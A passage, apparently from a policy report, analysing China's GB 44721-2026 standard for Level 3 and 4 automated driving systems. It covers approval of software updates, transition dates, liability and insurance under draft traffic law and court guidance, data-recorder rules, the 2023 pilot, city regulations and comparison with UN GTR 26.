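Software is the difficult case because it changes often. If every new version created a new type, a company that releases monthly updates would need 12 approvals a year and might delay a safety fix to avoid the paperwork. If only new functions created a new type, a company could replace the whole driving model without a new check, as long as the car still offered the same Level 3 expressway function.

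A better test is whether the update could change how the car drives. Retraining an end-to-end model can, unlike correcting a spelling mistake in a menu. The manufacturer would usually assess the update first, so the authorities need to inspect some of the updates it classes as minor.

Inspectors also need to know which software a car is running. A planned recommended standard would define a vehicle software identification number, which should make it easier to compare the software in a car on the road with the version the authorities approved. Drafting began in September 2026 on a 15-month schedule, so the standard may not be ready when GB 44721-2026 takes effect.

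### The transition dates

New models must comply immediately if their manufacturers apply for approval on or after 1 July 2027. Models already approved must comply from 1 August 2028, after a 13-month transition, according to Internet Info Agency's report on the approval draft. However, Chinese vehicle standards often require compliance "from the 13th month", which would mean 1 July 2028 if July 2027 counts as the first month. Manufacturers should check the date in the final text, because a one-month difference can affect tens of thousands of vehicles of a popular model.

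The gap between the two dates gives manufacturers a reason to get models approved before July 2027. A car approved in June 2027 could stay on sale for another year without meeting the standard, while one submitted for approval in July would have to meet it from the start. Some delay is fair to companies that designed their cars under the old rules, but buyers in early 2028 may find that some new Level 3 cars have not been through the three checks.

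### The planned traffic-rule test

The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the traffic police, is preparing another mandatory standard on whether automated vehicles obey traffic rules. The draft has been out for consultation since 3 September 2026. The project began in January on an 18-month schedule. The standard would take effect 12 months after publication, or about July 2028 if the project takes the full 18 months.

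Article 96 of the draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would require a vehicle to pass a traffic-rule test at a qualified institution when a company applies to make or import it. If the revision passes in this form, applicants will have to satisfy this test, designed by the police, as well as the industry ministry's three checks.

The China Road Traffic Safety Association's *Requirement and method of simulation test for compliance with traffic rules* (2025) is a voluntary forerunner that covers testing in simulation. Simulation suits traffic rules because a computer can test the same car with hundreds of junctions, signs and lane markings.

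The new test would overlap with GB 44721-2026, which also requires systems to obey traffic law, and with the track standard, under which a car fails if it crosses a solid line. A dedicated test could cover much more, such as whether a car follows a police officer's hand signals when they contradict the traffic lights. But a manufacturer may have to prove the same behaviour to two ministries, which could disagree.

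They might well disagree about a car that crosses a solid line to let a blocked ambulance through, since a test that only counts violations would penalise the car.

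## Who answers for a violation or crash

GB 44721-2026 leaves speeding fines and compensation for injured cyclists to traffic law and civil law, where many rules assume a human driver. Two documents from August and September 2026 begin to adapt those rules: a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law and a Supreme People's Court opinion that guides judges in disputes involving AI.

### How a breach of the standard counts in court

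Under China's Civil Code, a manufacturer must compensate people for harm caused by a defect in its product, even if the manufacturer took all reasonable care. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

The Product Quality Law, as revised in 2018, defines a defect as an unreasonable danger to people or property. Where a national or industry standard protects health and safety, a defect means a failure to meet that standard. This can make a claimant's case much easier, because they can point to the failure without proving that a better design was possible. Suppose a Level 3 system starts its minimal risk manoeuvre six seconds after a takeover request, although nothing has failed and the driver should have had at least ten. The claimant would still have to show that the missing four seconds contributed to the crash.

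A clause that requires a "reasonable control strategy" helps the claimant much less, because each side can find an expert to support its view of what was reasonable.

A manufacturer might use the same definition in its defence, arguing that a car that meets the standard has no defect. This argument is weaker than it would be for most products because GB 44721-2026 itself forbids unreasonable safety risks. An unreasonably dangerous car doesn't comply, even if it passed its confirmation tests and has type approval.

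The Product Quality Law also excuses a manufacturer if science could not have revealed the defect when the product entered circulation. Software updates complicate this defence. If a company sells a car in 2027 and retrains its driving model in 2029, a court has to decide which year's knowledge counts. The better answer is 2029, since the company chose to release the retrained model then and could have tested it with that year's methods.

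### What the data recorder keeps

A court can't apply any of these rules without knowing what the car did. GB 44497-2024, a mandatory standard in force since 1 January 2026, specifies a data recorder for vehicles at Level 3 and above. The details below come from *GB《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶数据记录系统》（征求意见稿）编制说明*, the project group's explanation of its September 2022 consultation draft, so the figures in the final standard may differ.

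The draft allows two designs. One saves data when something triggers it, and the other records continuously. Cars and light goods vehicles may use either. Buses and heavier lorries must record continuously, because the industry could not agree on what should count as a crash trigger for them. The triggered design works like this:

| Trigger | What the recorder saves |
|---|---|
| A collision | Up to 15 seconds before and 5 seconds after |
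| The system requests braking harder than 5 m/s² | The same |
| The system switches on or off, requests a takeover, starts a minimal risk manoeuvre or has a severe failure; the driver uses the on/off control | Data for that moment only |

The saved data include the car's speed and movement, the system's steering and braking decisions, and the type, position and speed of the objects it detected. They also cover the driver's seat belt, presence in the seat, pedal and steering inputs, and ability to take over. The recorder must also keep images or video of the surroundings. The drafters left out weather data because cars can't measure the weather accurately. After a crash in fog, the images or video may therefore be the only record of how thick the fog was.

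A triggered recorder must hold at least five of the longer records, and a continuous one at least eight hours of driving. Once the memory is full, new data replace the oldest. If a commuter uses the system for two hours a day, a continuous recorder with the minimum capacity overwrites a near miss after four days. Records of serious collisions have more protection. If they fill the memory, the recorder may erase them only after the manufacturer has stored copies securely on its own servers.

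Severe crashes are the hardest to record. If an impact cuts the power, the backup supply only has to last long enough to save the data from before the impact. If a second collision happens while the recorder is still saving data from the first, the recorder only has to log the time of the second, so the record of a pile-up might contain only the time of the impact that killed someone.

The standard is meant to let the authorities read the recorder's data without the manufacturer's help. A manufacturer must either give third parties a way to extract the data, with a public manual, or use a standard port and protocol. The recorder must also make tampering detectable. These rules don't give anyone a right to see the data, so an injured pedestrian would probably have to go through the police or a court to get it.

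The draft exempted new models from the requirements on video, power loss and data extraction until the 25th month after the standard took effect. If the final text kept that exemption, it lasts until January 2028, and some Level 3 cars approved in 2027 may have no video to settle a dispute.

### A crash two seconds after the driver takes over

A commuter is reading in a car travelling at 120 km/h when the automated driving system requests a takeover. Seven seconds later, the commuter takes the wheel and the system switches off. Two seconds after that, the car drifts into a van in the next lane.

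The record should show when the system issued the takeover request and when it switched off. Those two times are enough to establish that a human was driving at impact. The handover data should also show whether the commuter was holding the wheel, which would rebut a claim that the system switched off without handing over control.

The record might contain little else. The recorder works while the system is active, and for crashes during manual driving, the project group's note refers investigators to the car's ordinary event data recorder. The note doesn't make clear whether a collision two seconds after the handover triggers the 15-second record. A continuous recorder would have kept the seven seconds before the handover, including the system's estimate of the van's position. The manufacturer's choice of recorder could therefore lead to very different evidence from two identical crashes.

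Even a full record contains only what the system detected, so if the system missed the van, the data show an empty lane and only the video can show otherwise. The record also can't establish whether the commuter had noticed the van or whether the request came early enough. The commuter's lawyer could cite the simulator research in which drivers needed more than half a minute to steer steadily again, and argue that the design was defective even though it met the ten-second minimum.

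If the commuter had never responded, the ten-second wait and the stop would have taken 18.3 seconds in total. If a lorry had hit the car just as it came to rest, the record of the crash would have begun 3.3 seconds after the takeover request. The court would have data for the moment of the request but not for the next three seconds, when the commuter might have looked up and gone back to reading. Some members of the project group had proposed saving 18 seconds of data, which would have covered almost the whole sequence.

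### Violations under the draft traffic law

The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law had its first reading on 25 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026). The National People's Congress published the draft three days later and took comments until 26 September. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* listed no second reading as of 21 November. Chinese laws normally pass after three readings, so the text could still change and is not yet binding.

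It has a special chapter of nine articles on automated vehicles:

| Article | Main rule |
|---|---|
| 95 | Ordinary rules apply when the system is off, and to cars that have only driver assistance |
| 96 | Vehicles must pass a traffic-rule test, and the system must not switch on outside its design operating conditions |
| 97 | The manufacturer or importer answers for violations while the system is driving |
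| 98 | Police may obtain the vehicle's data after a crash, and the manufacturer or importer must cooperate |
| 99 | Automated vehicles need compulsory liability insurance |
| 100 | Manufacturers must protect vehicle data and supply the police with what they need |
| 101 | Authorities may suspend or ban a system that poses a risk, and require recalls, repairs or compensation |
| 102 | Manufacturers must train owners and describe the system truthfully, including in advertising |
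| 103 | The public security ministry and other departments will write the detailed procedures |

Article 97 makes the biggest change. If a Level 3 car missed a temporary speed limit and drove through roadworks at 100 km/h, the manufacturer would have to deal with the violation unless it could prove that the automated driving function had nothing to do with it. It could probably prove this for a different violation, such as a passenger throwing rubbish out of the window.

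Putting the burden of proof on the manufacturer makes sense because it has the software and test records, which the owner lacks. But the article doesn't specify who must prove that the system was on. A roadside camera can't show this, so the police would need the manufacturer's data to know whom to pursue. That makes the duty in Article 100 to supply data essential.

In China Youth Daily's *为自动驾驶划定安全红线* (2026), the law professor Zheng Zhifeng argued that rules based on a driver's conduct and fault need to change when the system does the driving. Zheng thought Article 97 fitted the technology well and would reassure buyers. Zheng also welcomed the ban on misleading descriptions, because some users had trusted driver assistance too much and failed to take over in an emergency.

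The draft does not set special fines for manufacturers. Its ordinary range for drivers is 50 to 200 yuan, or up to 500 in serious cases. One such fine is negligible for a carmaker, but if 100,000 cars each broke a rule once a month, fines of 200 yuan would cost it 240 million yuan a year. A suspension under Article 101 is the greater threat, because it would disable a function that customers had paid for.

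To use that power well, the authorities need to see patterns that a single crash doesn't reveal. A planned mandatory standard would require cars with Level 2 or higher systems to report safety events to a national platform through company platforms. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, drafting began on 30 September 2026 under an 18-month schedule, so the standard may not be ready before spring 2028. Until then, if one manufacturer's cars stop late in several provinces, the incidents could look unrelated to everyone but the manufacturer.

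### Who compensates the victim

Article 97 deals with violations and doesn't say who compensates a person the car injures. *Page-Aligned Guide to Automated-Driving Provisions*, an unofficial English guide to the draft, places the special chapter within the general crash rules of Articles 85 to 94. Under those rules, the compulsory insurer pays first, up to its limit. If the car hit a blameless pedestrian, the "motor vehicle side" pays the rest, and it pays up to 10 percent even when it is not at fault. The draft doesn't define who is on that side when the system is driving, so claimants will probably claim first against the owner or operator, as they do now.

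The Supreme People's Court issued its opinion on 7 September 2026. According to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the opinion creates no new law but guides courts in applying existing law, and carries considerable practical authority. It generally applies ordinary fault liability to harm involving AI, so the claimant must prove that the defendant was at fault. This rule does not apply where existing law provides otherwise, as it does for defective products.

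Under Article 11 of the opinion, courts are to decide crash compensation according to the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law. A victim may also claim against the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash. Internet Info Agency's *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026) reported that buyers can sue over false or misleading statements about a car's level of automation.

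When a defect and a driver's fault together cause the same harm, the victim may claim against both under Article 1172 of the Civil Code, which divides the compensation by responsibility. If a court blames the defect for 70 percent of a loss of one million yuan, the manufacturer owes 700,000 yuan and the driver owes 300,000. If the court can't tell how much each contributed, each owes 500,000. Internet Info Agency extends this part of the opinion to automated vehicles, while *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* limits it to driver assistance. The difference may not matter much, because Article 1172 covers separate wrongs in general.

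The opinion's provision on evidence may be its most useful one for victims. If a court needs event records to find the cause of a crash, it may order the manufacturer, seller, operator or anyone else who controls the data to produce true and complete records. This helps claimants who can't read the recorder themselves, but not if the recorder has overwritten the data or never saved it.

### Insurance

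Article 99 of the draft law leaves the details of compulsory insurance to the State Council and doesn't specify whether the owner or the manufacturer must buy the policy. The details matter because regulators set the limit of the ordinary compulsory policy at only 200,000 yuan per crash in 2020, while compensation for a death in a large city usually exceeds a million yuan. The article also encourages manufacturers, importers, owners and managers to buy commercial cover.

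An insurer that pays for a crash under a commercial policy can generally try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Hiring experts to look for a defect in the driving software would be worthwhile after a death, but not over a 3,000-yuan bumper. The owner's insurer would therefore probably bear the cost of minor crashes, even when the system was at fault, and pass it on to owners through higher premiums. A shared policy partly funded by the manufacturer would avoid many of these disputes.

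Some carmakers already offer to pay for crashes involving driver assistance. BYD offers a free one-year guarantee on its city navigation function, according to Internet Info Agency's *Automakers Diverge on Liability Models Amid Rise of ADAS* (2026). If the owner uses the function correctly and the car is at fault in a crash, BYD covers all the economic losses, with no upper limit. After a serious crash, the main dispute is likely to be over what counts as correct use.

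Even if BYD pays a driver's bills, the driver can still be held criminally liable. Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reported on guiding criminal cases in which the court held that drivers remain fully responsible for safe driving after they switch on driver assistance.

### What lawyers and companies still dispute

The hardest case is the Level 3 driver who ignores a takeover request. Ji Xuehong would hold the driver responsible, but under the draft law the driver would probably not answer for violations, since the system is still driving until the car stops. If the car stops illegally in a live lane, the manufacturer could hardly prove that the minimal risk manoeuvre was unrelated to the automated driving function. For compensation, a court could still find the driver partly at fault for sleeping through the alarm.

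Another gap is that Article 97 names manufacturers and importers but not robotaxi operators. If an operator doesn't clean a car's cameras and the car runs a red light, the manufacturer must deal with the violation first. It may argue that the dirty cameras caused the violation, but a car that meets the standard should have detected that its view was impaired. Manufacturers will probably write contracts that let them recover the costs of such violations from operators.

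In an industry study supported by Changan and other companies, 赵, 崔 and 刘 (2026) list outdated legislation and the difficulty of explaining driving algorithms among the obstacles to large-scale use. The second problem also affects court cases, because experts may be able to show that a car using an end-to-end model turned left but not why. A claimant could get around this by showing that the car did something a competent, attentive driver would have avoided, and that no outside cause explains it.

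Criminal law is further behind. Pi Yong, in *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任*, argues that existing offences hardly fit a crash in which the system was in control. In Pi's view, a person in the driver's seat who fails to take over, or takes over too late to change the outcome, commits no traffic offence unless a special law makes that an offence. Pi also argues that compliance with algorithm safety standards only makes production lawful, and proposes that manufacturers be criminally liable in serious circumstances if they refuse to manage the safety of cars in use.

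For driver assistance, *论智能辅助场景下交通事故的刑事责任* sees more scope for criminal liability under existing law. It argues that a carmaker could be charged with negligently causing death or serious injury if a technical defect caused the crash and the company could have foreseen it with the technology of the time. A prosecutor might bring the same charges after a Level 3 or 4 crash, where the case against the manufacturer looks stronger because no human was supposed to be watching the road. The special chapter of the draft traffic law creates no offence for a manufacturer whose system kills someone.

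## How the standard fits with China's other rules for automated vehicles

Meeting GB 44721-2026 gets a model through product approval, but before a car may drive itself on a public road, its owner must register it and the traffic rules must allow the system to drive there. A company that sells rides also needs a transport licence.

### Four permissions, two vehicles

Suppose the commuter buys a Level 3 car and a company puts a robotaxi into service, both new models approved after 1 July 2027.

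| Permission | Authority | Private Level 3 car | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product approval | Industry ministry | Carmaker applies | Carmaker applies |
| Registration | City traffic police | Commuter applies | Operating company applies |
| Use of the road | City authorities now; national traffic law if the revision passes | Unsettled until then | Only where the city allows it |
| Transport licence | Transport authority | Not needed | Needed for the company and the vehicle |

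The first two steps resemble those for any other car. The ministry adds the model to its public catalogue, and the owner takes the car to the police with proof of identity, purchase, tax and insurance.

Private cars may be held up at the third step. The current Road Traffic Safety Law has no provisions on automated driving, and its implementing regulations forbid drivers from making handheld phone calls or watching television. A commuter who watches a film while an approved system drives could still be fined. The draft revision of the law would let owners of registered cars use the system anywhere within its design operating conditions. If it hasn't passed by July 2027, owners of Level 3 cars will have to rely on local legislation, where it exists.

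Shanghai's measures of October 2026 set out the requirements for robotaxis most clearly. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, a vehicle in commercial service must be listed in the ministry's catalogue and have proper registration documents. The operator also needs a road-transport business qualification and an operating permit for the vehicle.

Ordinary taxi licensing requires permits for the company, the car and the driver, but a driverless taxi has no driver to hold one. Shanghai adopted a new taxi ordinance on 20 November 2026. Its October consultation draft kept all three permits and offered only general support for automated taxis, though the final text may differ.

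Other cities let companies charge fares earlier. In Jiangmen, a company can apply to run a paid pilot with nobody in the driver's seat once it has completed 200,000 km of road testing and 100,000 km of demonstration runs and carried 10,000 passengers. Vehicles on test plates count towards the required fleet of 20. The ministry enforces GB 44721-2026 through type approval, so the standard may have little direct effect on such pilots. A robotaxi company could earn fares in Jiangmen with a model that Shanghai would not accept for commercial service.

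### The pilot of November 2023

Before the standard, carmakers had no ordinary route to approval for a Level 3 or Level 4 model. On 17 November 2023 the ministries responsible for industry, police, housing and transport opened a special one. The law firm Han Kun (2023) described the procedure:

1. A licensed carmaker and a company that would operate the cars applied together, with the consent of the city where the cars would run.
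2. The province's industry department reviewed the application with other local agencies and recommended it. The four ministries chose the participants.
3. The carmaker tested the model under a plan that the industry and police ministries had confirmed. Technical bodies commissioned by the industry ministry assessed the plan and the results.
4. The carmaker applied for product approval, which the industry ministry could limit to a certain period and area.
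5. The operating company ran the approved cars on designated roads.

Nine carmakers, including BYD, Changan, GAC, Nio and SAIC, entered the pilot in June 2024, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China grants approvals to nine automakers for public trials*. The first product approvals came on 15 December 2025, almost 25 months after the pilot launched. TechNode's *China grants market access to its first batch of L3 autonomous driving* (2025) gives the models and speed limits, and the Taiwanese financial news site cnyes lists the roads and operating companies.

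| | Changan SC7000AAARBEV | Arcfox BJ7001A61NBEV |
|---|---|---|
| City | Chongqing | Beijing |
| Maximum speed | 50 km/h, in congestion only | 80 km/h |
| Driving | Single lane, highways and urban expressways | Single lane, highways and urban expressways |
| Roads | Designated sections, including the Inner Ring Expressway and Yudu Avenue | Sections of the Beijing–Taipei, Airport North and Daxing Airport expressways |
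| Operating company | Chongqing Changan Chelian Technology | Beijing Chuxing Automobile Service |

Changan said it supported its application with more than five million kilometres of road testing, Just Auto reported. But its system worked only in traffic jams, and neither car could have driven the commuter along an expressway at 100 km/h. Beijing issued plates for three Arcfox cars on 23 December. The Beijing News' *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates for Highway Autonomous* (2025) reports that the cars' software disables the automated driving function away from the approved roads.

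The pilot's rules on users were just as restrictive. Under the pilot guide, only the operating company may use the cars, so a family can't take part by buying one. The company must be a legal entity with premises in the city. It needs at least five million yuan of accident insurance per car on top of the compulsory policy, and it can't transfer a car's registration during the pilot.

The person in the driver's seat is a trained safety officer with a contract and at least three years' driving experience. While the system is on, the officer must monitor the car and its surroundings, much as a Level 2 driver does. The pilot therefore tests Level 3 technology without its main benefit, letting the driver stop watching the road. The rule also applies to Level 4 cars, so the pilot does not allow an empty driver's seat. Companies have tested driverless robotaxis under separate national rules from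 2021 and under local rules.

cnyes wrote that responsibility for crashes would shift to the carmaker and its suppliers when the system was driving within its limits. The pilot guide is less generous to operators. After the insurer has paid, the operating company owes whatever compensation the law assigns to the car's side. It can then try to recover the money from a carmaker or anyone else who was at fault.

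The guide also sets thresholds for suspending a system or ending a model's participation. If the system causes three violations worth at least three penalty points each, or two crashes for which it is at least equally responsible, the traffic police may refer the case to the city authorities. If the authorities find a hazard, they suspend that version of the system in every car of the model. If a car is mainly responsible for a death because of its system, the model's participation ends and the carmaker must switch the function off.

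That last rule suits a few test cars but not cars sold in large numbers. If 100,000 cars each drove 5,000 km a year on a system that caused one death every two billion kilometres, the system would cause a death about every four years. The rule would eventually end its use, even though it would be ten times safer than the attentive drivers in the earlier example.

### What happens to the pilot now

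The pilot has no announced end date. When it began, Han Kun noted that the documents did not specify whether it would expire or what would happen to the cars if it did. The ministry didn't clarify this when it announced the standard.

The standard can replace the pilot's approval stage. From July 2027 a carmaker can apply under published requirements instead of waiting for four ministries to select it. The two cars approved in 2025 presumably count as existing models, so they would have until mid-2028 to comply if their conditional approvals last that long.

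The pilot's road-use stage has no national replacement yet. Until the traffic law changes, the authorities could still restrict cars that meet the standard to designated roads and require safety officers, or let cities set their own terms. The first option would be hard to justify for long, because a driver who has to keep watching the road has little reason to pay extra for Level 3.

### The Level 2 rules and the Xiaomi crash

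Far more people use Level 2 systems than Level 3 or 4 systems. By August 2026, about 61 million passenger cars in China had a Level 2 system, and about 15 million of those had navigation assistance, which follows a route and changes lanes, according to Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026). The mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026, applies to new models submitted for approval from 1 January 2027, six months before the Level 3 and 4 standard does.

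The ministry started work on it in 2024, as Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) reported. A crash in March 2025 made it much more urgent. A Xiaomi SU7, an electric saloon, crashed on an expressway during or just after use of its navigation assistance, and the driver and two passengers died.

Yicai attributed the crash to the driver's misuse of the system, but Xiaomi's account makes the cause less clear. According to Xiaomi, the car was travelling at 116 km/h when it detected roadworks, warned the driver and began to slow down. The driver then took over, and seconds later the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h. The car had also issued a distraction alert and a hands-off warning in the previous 15 minutes. Either a more attentive driver or a better system might have detected the roadworks sooner.

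The crash also raised doubts about how carmakers advertised driver assistance. When the ministry published its draft in September 2025, an official complained that companies had used terms such as "advanced autonomous driving" and "zero takeover" to blur the difference between assistance and automation. The official linked this to driver complacency and fatal accidents, according to EVMagz.

The rules address both problems. They divide systems into basic single-lane, basic multi-lane and navigation-assisted types, with no category for marketing labels such as "L2.9". Manufacturers must explain the system to users and provide training. Cars must record data, and the system must check that drivers have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road.

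China Services Info's *Draft standards for driver assistance tech a milestone* reports that the draft requires the system to shut down for at least 30 minutes if a driver ignores the warnings or is repeatedly inattentive. At 100 km/h, that is at least 50 km without assistance. This should deter people from reading at the wheel. But a drowsy driver loses the assistance just when they are driving badly, so the car should also urge them to stop and rest.

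Accounts of the final rules differ on junctions. Gasgoo wrote in November that navigation assistance must disengage before intersections. But Gasgoo's *Draft for approval of mandatory national standard for safety requirements*, which covers the April 2026 text, listed technical requirements for driving through intersections and roundabouts. Those requirements would make little sense if every system had to disengage first, so the November article probably describes a narrower rule.

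Under the Level 3 standard, a commuter may read while the system drives on the expressway. If the car changes to Level 2 at the exit and the commuter keeps reading, the Level 2 standard requires the car to issue warnings and eventually lock the commuter out of the system. A manufacturer that offers both levels in one car therefore has to make the change unmistakable.

The new rules don't change the 61 million cars already equipped. For those cars, regulators have to rely on other measures, such as the enforcement campaign that began in August 2026, which also checks whether marketing matches what the cars can do.

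### Cybersecurity and software updates

Two older mandatory standards protect the software that GB 44721-2026 assesses. GB 44495-2024 covers cybersecurity and GB 44496-2024 covers software updates. Both formally took effect on 1 January 2026, but an amendment that month applied them to models submitted for approval from 1 July 2026.

The cybersecurity standard requires manufacturers to have a cybersecurity management system and to protect the car's external connections, communications, updates and data. These protections matter more as automation increases. If an attacker sends a false command to accelerate, the driver of a Level 2 car is supposed to be watching and may be able to brake, but a robotaxi may have nobody on board who can.

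Under the pilot guide, a car has to withstand forged messages, attacks through its USB or diagnostic port and unauthorised changes to its code. The manufacturer must also have dealt with any high-risk vulnerability that an authoritative database published more than six months earlier.

The update standard covers software that the manufacturer authorises. Under the similar rules in the pilot guide, the car must notify the user of an update, get consent and check that it has enough power. If the update affects driving safety, the car must prevent anyone from driving it during installation. If installation fails, the car must return to a working version or stay in a safe state. Manufacturers must keep update records until ten years after production of the model ends.

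The three standards cover different failures. An authentic, correctly installed update can still make the car brake too late for a stationary lorry, which GB 44721-2026 is meant to prevent. But the safety case under that standard gives little assurance if an attacker can replace the software it describes.

In the pilot, the operating company can decline an update, so two cars of the same model may drive differently. That is acceptable if the update adds a lane-change feature, but if it fixes a system that misses pedestrians, it is safer to disable automated driving until the owner accepts the update.

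### Parking, marker lights and other rules on the way

A manufacturer planning a new model has to work with several start dates. The Level 2 date in the table comes from Gasgoo, and the others come from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

| Mandatory standard | Subject | Start |
|---|---|---|
| GB 44495-2024, GB 44496-2024 | Cybersecurity, software updates | 1 July 2026 for new approvals |
| GB 47955-2026 | Level 2 assistance | 1 January 2027 |
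| GB 44721-2026 | Level 3 and Level 4 systems | 1 July 2027 |
| GB 7258-2026 | General safety of motor vehicles | 1 July 2027 |
| GB 48319-2026, GB 48320-2026 | Security of location and mapping data | 1 October 2027 |
| Draft | Automated parking | 1 January 2028 (proposed) |
| Draft | External lights, including marker lamps | 1 January 2028 (proposed) |
| Draft | Vehicle data security | 1 July 2028 (proposed) |

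The draft standard for automated parking covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems, such as one that lets the driver get out at the entrance to a car park while the car finds a space. Like GB 44721-2026, it requires a safety assurance system, safety documentation and confirmation tests on real cars and in simulation. The ministry is also consulting on a separate standard for parking systems that only assist the driver. Comments on both drafts close on 19 December 2026.

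If the proposed date holds, automated parking will have no mandatory safety standard of its own for the first six months after GB 44721-2026 takes effect, only a recommended one, GB/T 47031-2026. Parking speeds are low, but people walk between vehicles in car parks, and a bumper can hide a child from a camera.

The lighting draft would allow blue-green marker lamps only on cars whose Level 3 or higher systems meet GB 44721-2026. The lamps would turn on when the system starts driving and turn off when it stops driving, and the driver could not control them manually. This would prevent the lamps from being used to make a Level 2 car look self-driving.

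The lamps would be optional, however, so a vehicle without one could still be driving itself. Compulsory lamps would be more useful to police and other drivers. A Huzhou city regulation has required external mode lights on automated vehicles since 1 July 2026, so a manufacturer may need them there even if the national standard makes them optional.

### Shenzhen, Beijing and Chongqing

Cities began to legislate before the national rules were ready, and they chose different approaches.

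| | Shenzhen | Beijing | Chongqing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main regulation in force | August 2022, amended text July 2026 | April 2025 | November 2026 |
| Approach | Registers models from the national catalogue or its own | Requires testing with a safety officer before driverless testing | Separates applications for tests from those for trial services |
| Notable rule | Cars must send safety data to a government platform | Recognises results from elsewhere | Manufacturers must assess driving on mountain roads |

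Shenzhen went furthest towards a system of its own. As a special economic zone, it can adapt some national laws within its territory. Its police register Level 3 and Level 4 cars listed in the city's own product catalogue, including models that aren't in the national catalogue. If a car qualifies only through the local catalogue, its permission doesn't apply outside Shenzhen.

Beijing's testing measures, adopted in October 2025, cover Levels 3 to 5. In Chongqing, applications for tests and demonstrations go to the industry authority, while applications for demonstration operations, a later stage, go to the transport authority. Manufacturers there must assess how their systems handle steep gradients, sharp bends, tunnels, rain and fog. This requirement suits a city of hills and bridges, where a system tuned on Beijing's flat roads may misjudge a junction just over a crest.

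Coordination takes effort even within one city. Six agencies jointly issued Chongqing's rules for the national pilot (2023). A city notice (2024) opened ten ordinary roads and seven urban expressways to the pilot, totaling only 125.5 km.

The national standard sets one technical minimum for approved vehicles in all these cities, so a carmaker shouldn't have to prove separately in each city that its Level 3 system gives drivers ten seconds to take over.

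Local operating conditions still vary under the standard. Pingshan, for example, requires 15,000 km of local testing before a vehicle configuration first runs without anyone in the driver's seat. Up to five matching vehicles may share the distance. Five vehicles each driving 200 km a day would finish in 15 days, which is a modest burden. If ten districts had the same rule and the company tested in them one after another, testing would take five months.

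Local testing was easier to justify when there was no national standard. Once a vehicle model has passed the national checks, a city could accept those results and test only what is unusual about its own roads. Some cities already recognise test results from elsewhere.

The rules also differ on who is legally responsible when an automated system causes a traffic violation. In Jiaxing, police take action against the vehicle's owner or manager, while the draft national law would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible. A product standard like GB 44721-2026 can't resolve this difference. If the draft passes, Jiaxing will have to change its rule, because local regulations must conform to national law.

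Software updates can require separate paperwork in different cities. In Shenzhen, manufacturers or sellers must file updates to automated driving functions with the city's industry authorities. Shanghai requires approval from a joint working group for updates during demonstration operations. A company running one fleet across both cities could therefore have a safety fix ready but be allowed to install it in only one. A shared national filing that cities could consult would avoid this.

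### The goals for 2030

On 10 September 2026, nine central agencies published a 2026–2030 plan for intelligent and electric vehicles. Besides the safety goal described earlier, the plan aims for large-scale use of vehicles with automated driving functions by 2030, and for highly automated driving on highways, urban expressways and some city streets. It covers buses, long-distance lorries and urban delivery as well as passenger cars.

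An earlier missed target is a reason to be cautious about the timetable. According to Han Kun, a 2020 government strategy aimed for large-scale production of Level 3 cars by 2025. By the end of 2025, the ministry had approved two models, both restricted to a few roads.

Manufacturers are better placed this time, because they have a published standard to design for and several years of road experience. But the plan also calls for changes to the laws on vehicle approval, road traffic, commercial transport, mapping and insurance. If changing the traffic law took until 2028, the industry would have about two years to move from restricted fleets to large-scale use.

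## Comparison with UN, EU and US rules

China wrote its standard while the UN was finishing the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. The UN's vehicle forum adopted those rules on 24 June 2026 as two documents with largely matching technical requirements, Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) and UN Regulation 185. The forum adopted two because it works under two treaties, and China belongs to only one of them.

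### The two treaties

The 1958 Agreement suits places where an authority approves each vehicle model before sale, such as Japan, South Korea and the EU. Members that apply a UN Regulation treat it as binding and recognise each other's approvals under it, so a headlamp approved in Germany needs no second approval in Japan.

The 1998 Agreement also accommodates countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It produces global technical regulations, which bind manufacturers only once a country writes them into its own rules. China, the United States and Canada belong to this treaty but not to the 1958 Agreement, according to Bennett Jones. The EU belongs to both.

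The forum adopts UN Regulations by qualified majority, but a global technical regulation needs a consensus of the members present and voting, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026). Either China or the United States could therefore have blocked GTR 26 on its own, which probably helps explain why the text has so few fixed limits.

A country that adopts a global regulation doesn't have to incorporate all of it into its national rules. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each member should start its national process for incorporating all or part of the text. If a member concludes that it can't do so, it notifies the forum in writing and gives the reason. China was therefore free to take parts of GTR 26, add to them or decline with an explanation.

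Regulation 185 can't take effect before about 30 January 2027, although UN News expected the new rules to enter into force about a month after the vote. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 Agreement on 30 July, the day China issued its own standard. They have six months from that date to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. Individual members can still choose not to apply it.

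### What the UN framework requires

GTR 26 and Regulation 185 cover Levels 3 to 5 and require much the same evidence as the Chinese standard: an audited safety management system, a safety case, and results from simulation, tracks and public roads. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the GTR sorts driving functions by whether they need a "fallback user", someone who must take over on request, as at Level 3.

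Bennett Jones also lists several requirements that matter mainly after sale:

- Manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year.
- Reportable events include emergency manoeuvres, driving outside the design operating conditions, cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications, as well as collisions.
- Vehicles must allow someone to shut down automated driving remotely, and it must stay off until authorisation is restored.
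- The software must not change its driving behaviour by learning in the car.

The last rule keeps cars on the road the same as the one the assessors examined. Without it, a car might learn that other drivers usually brake when it pushes into a gap, and start merging more aggressively. A manufacturer can still retrain its model on fleet data, but must check the result and release it as an update.

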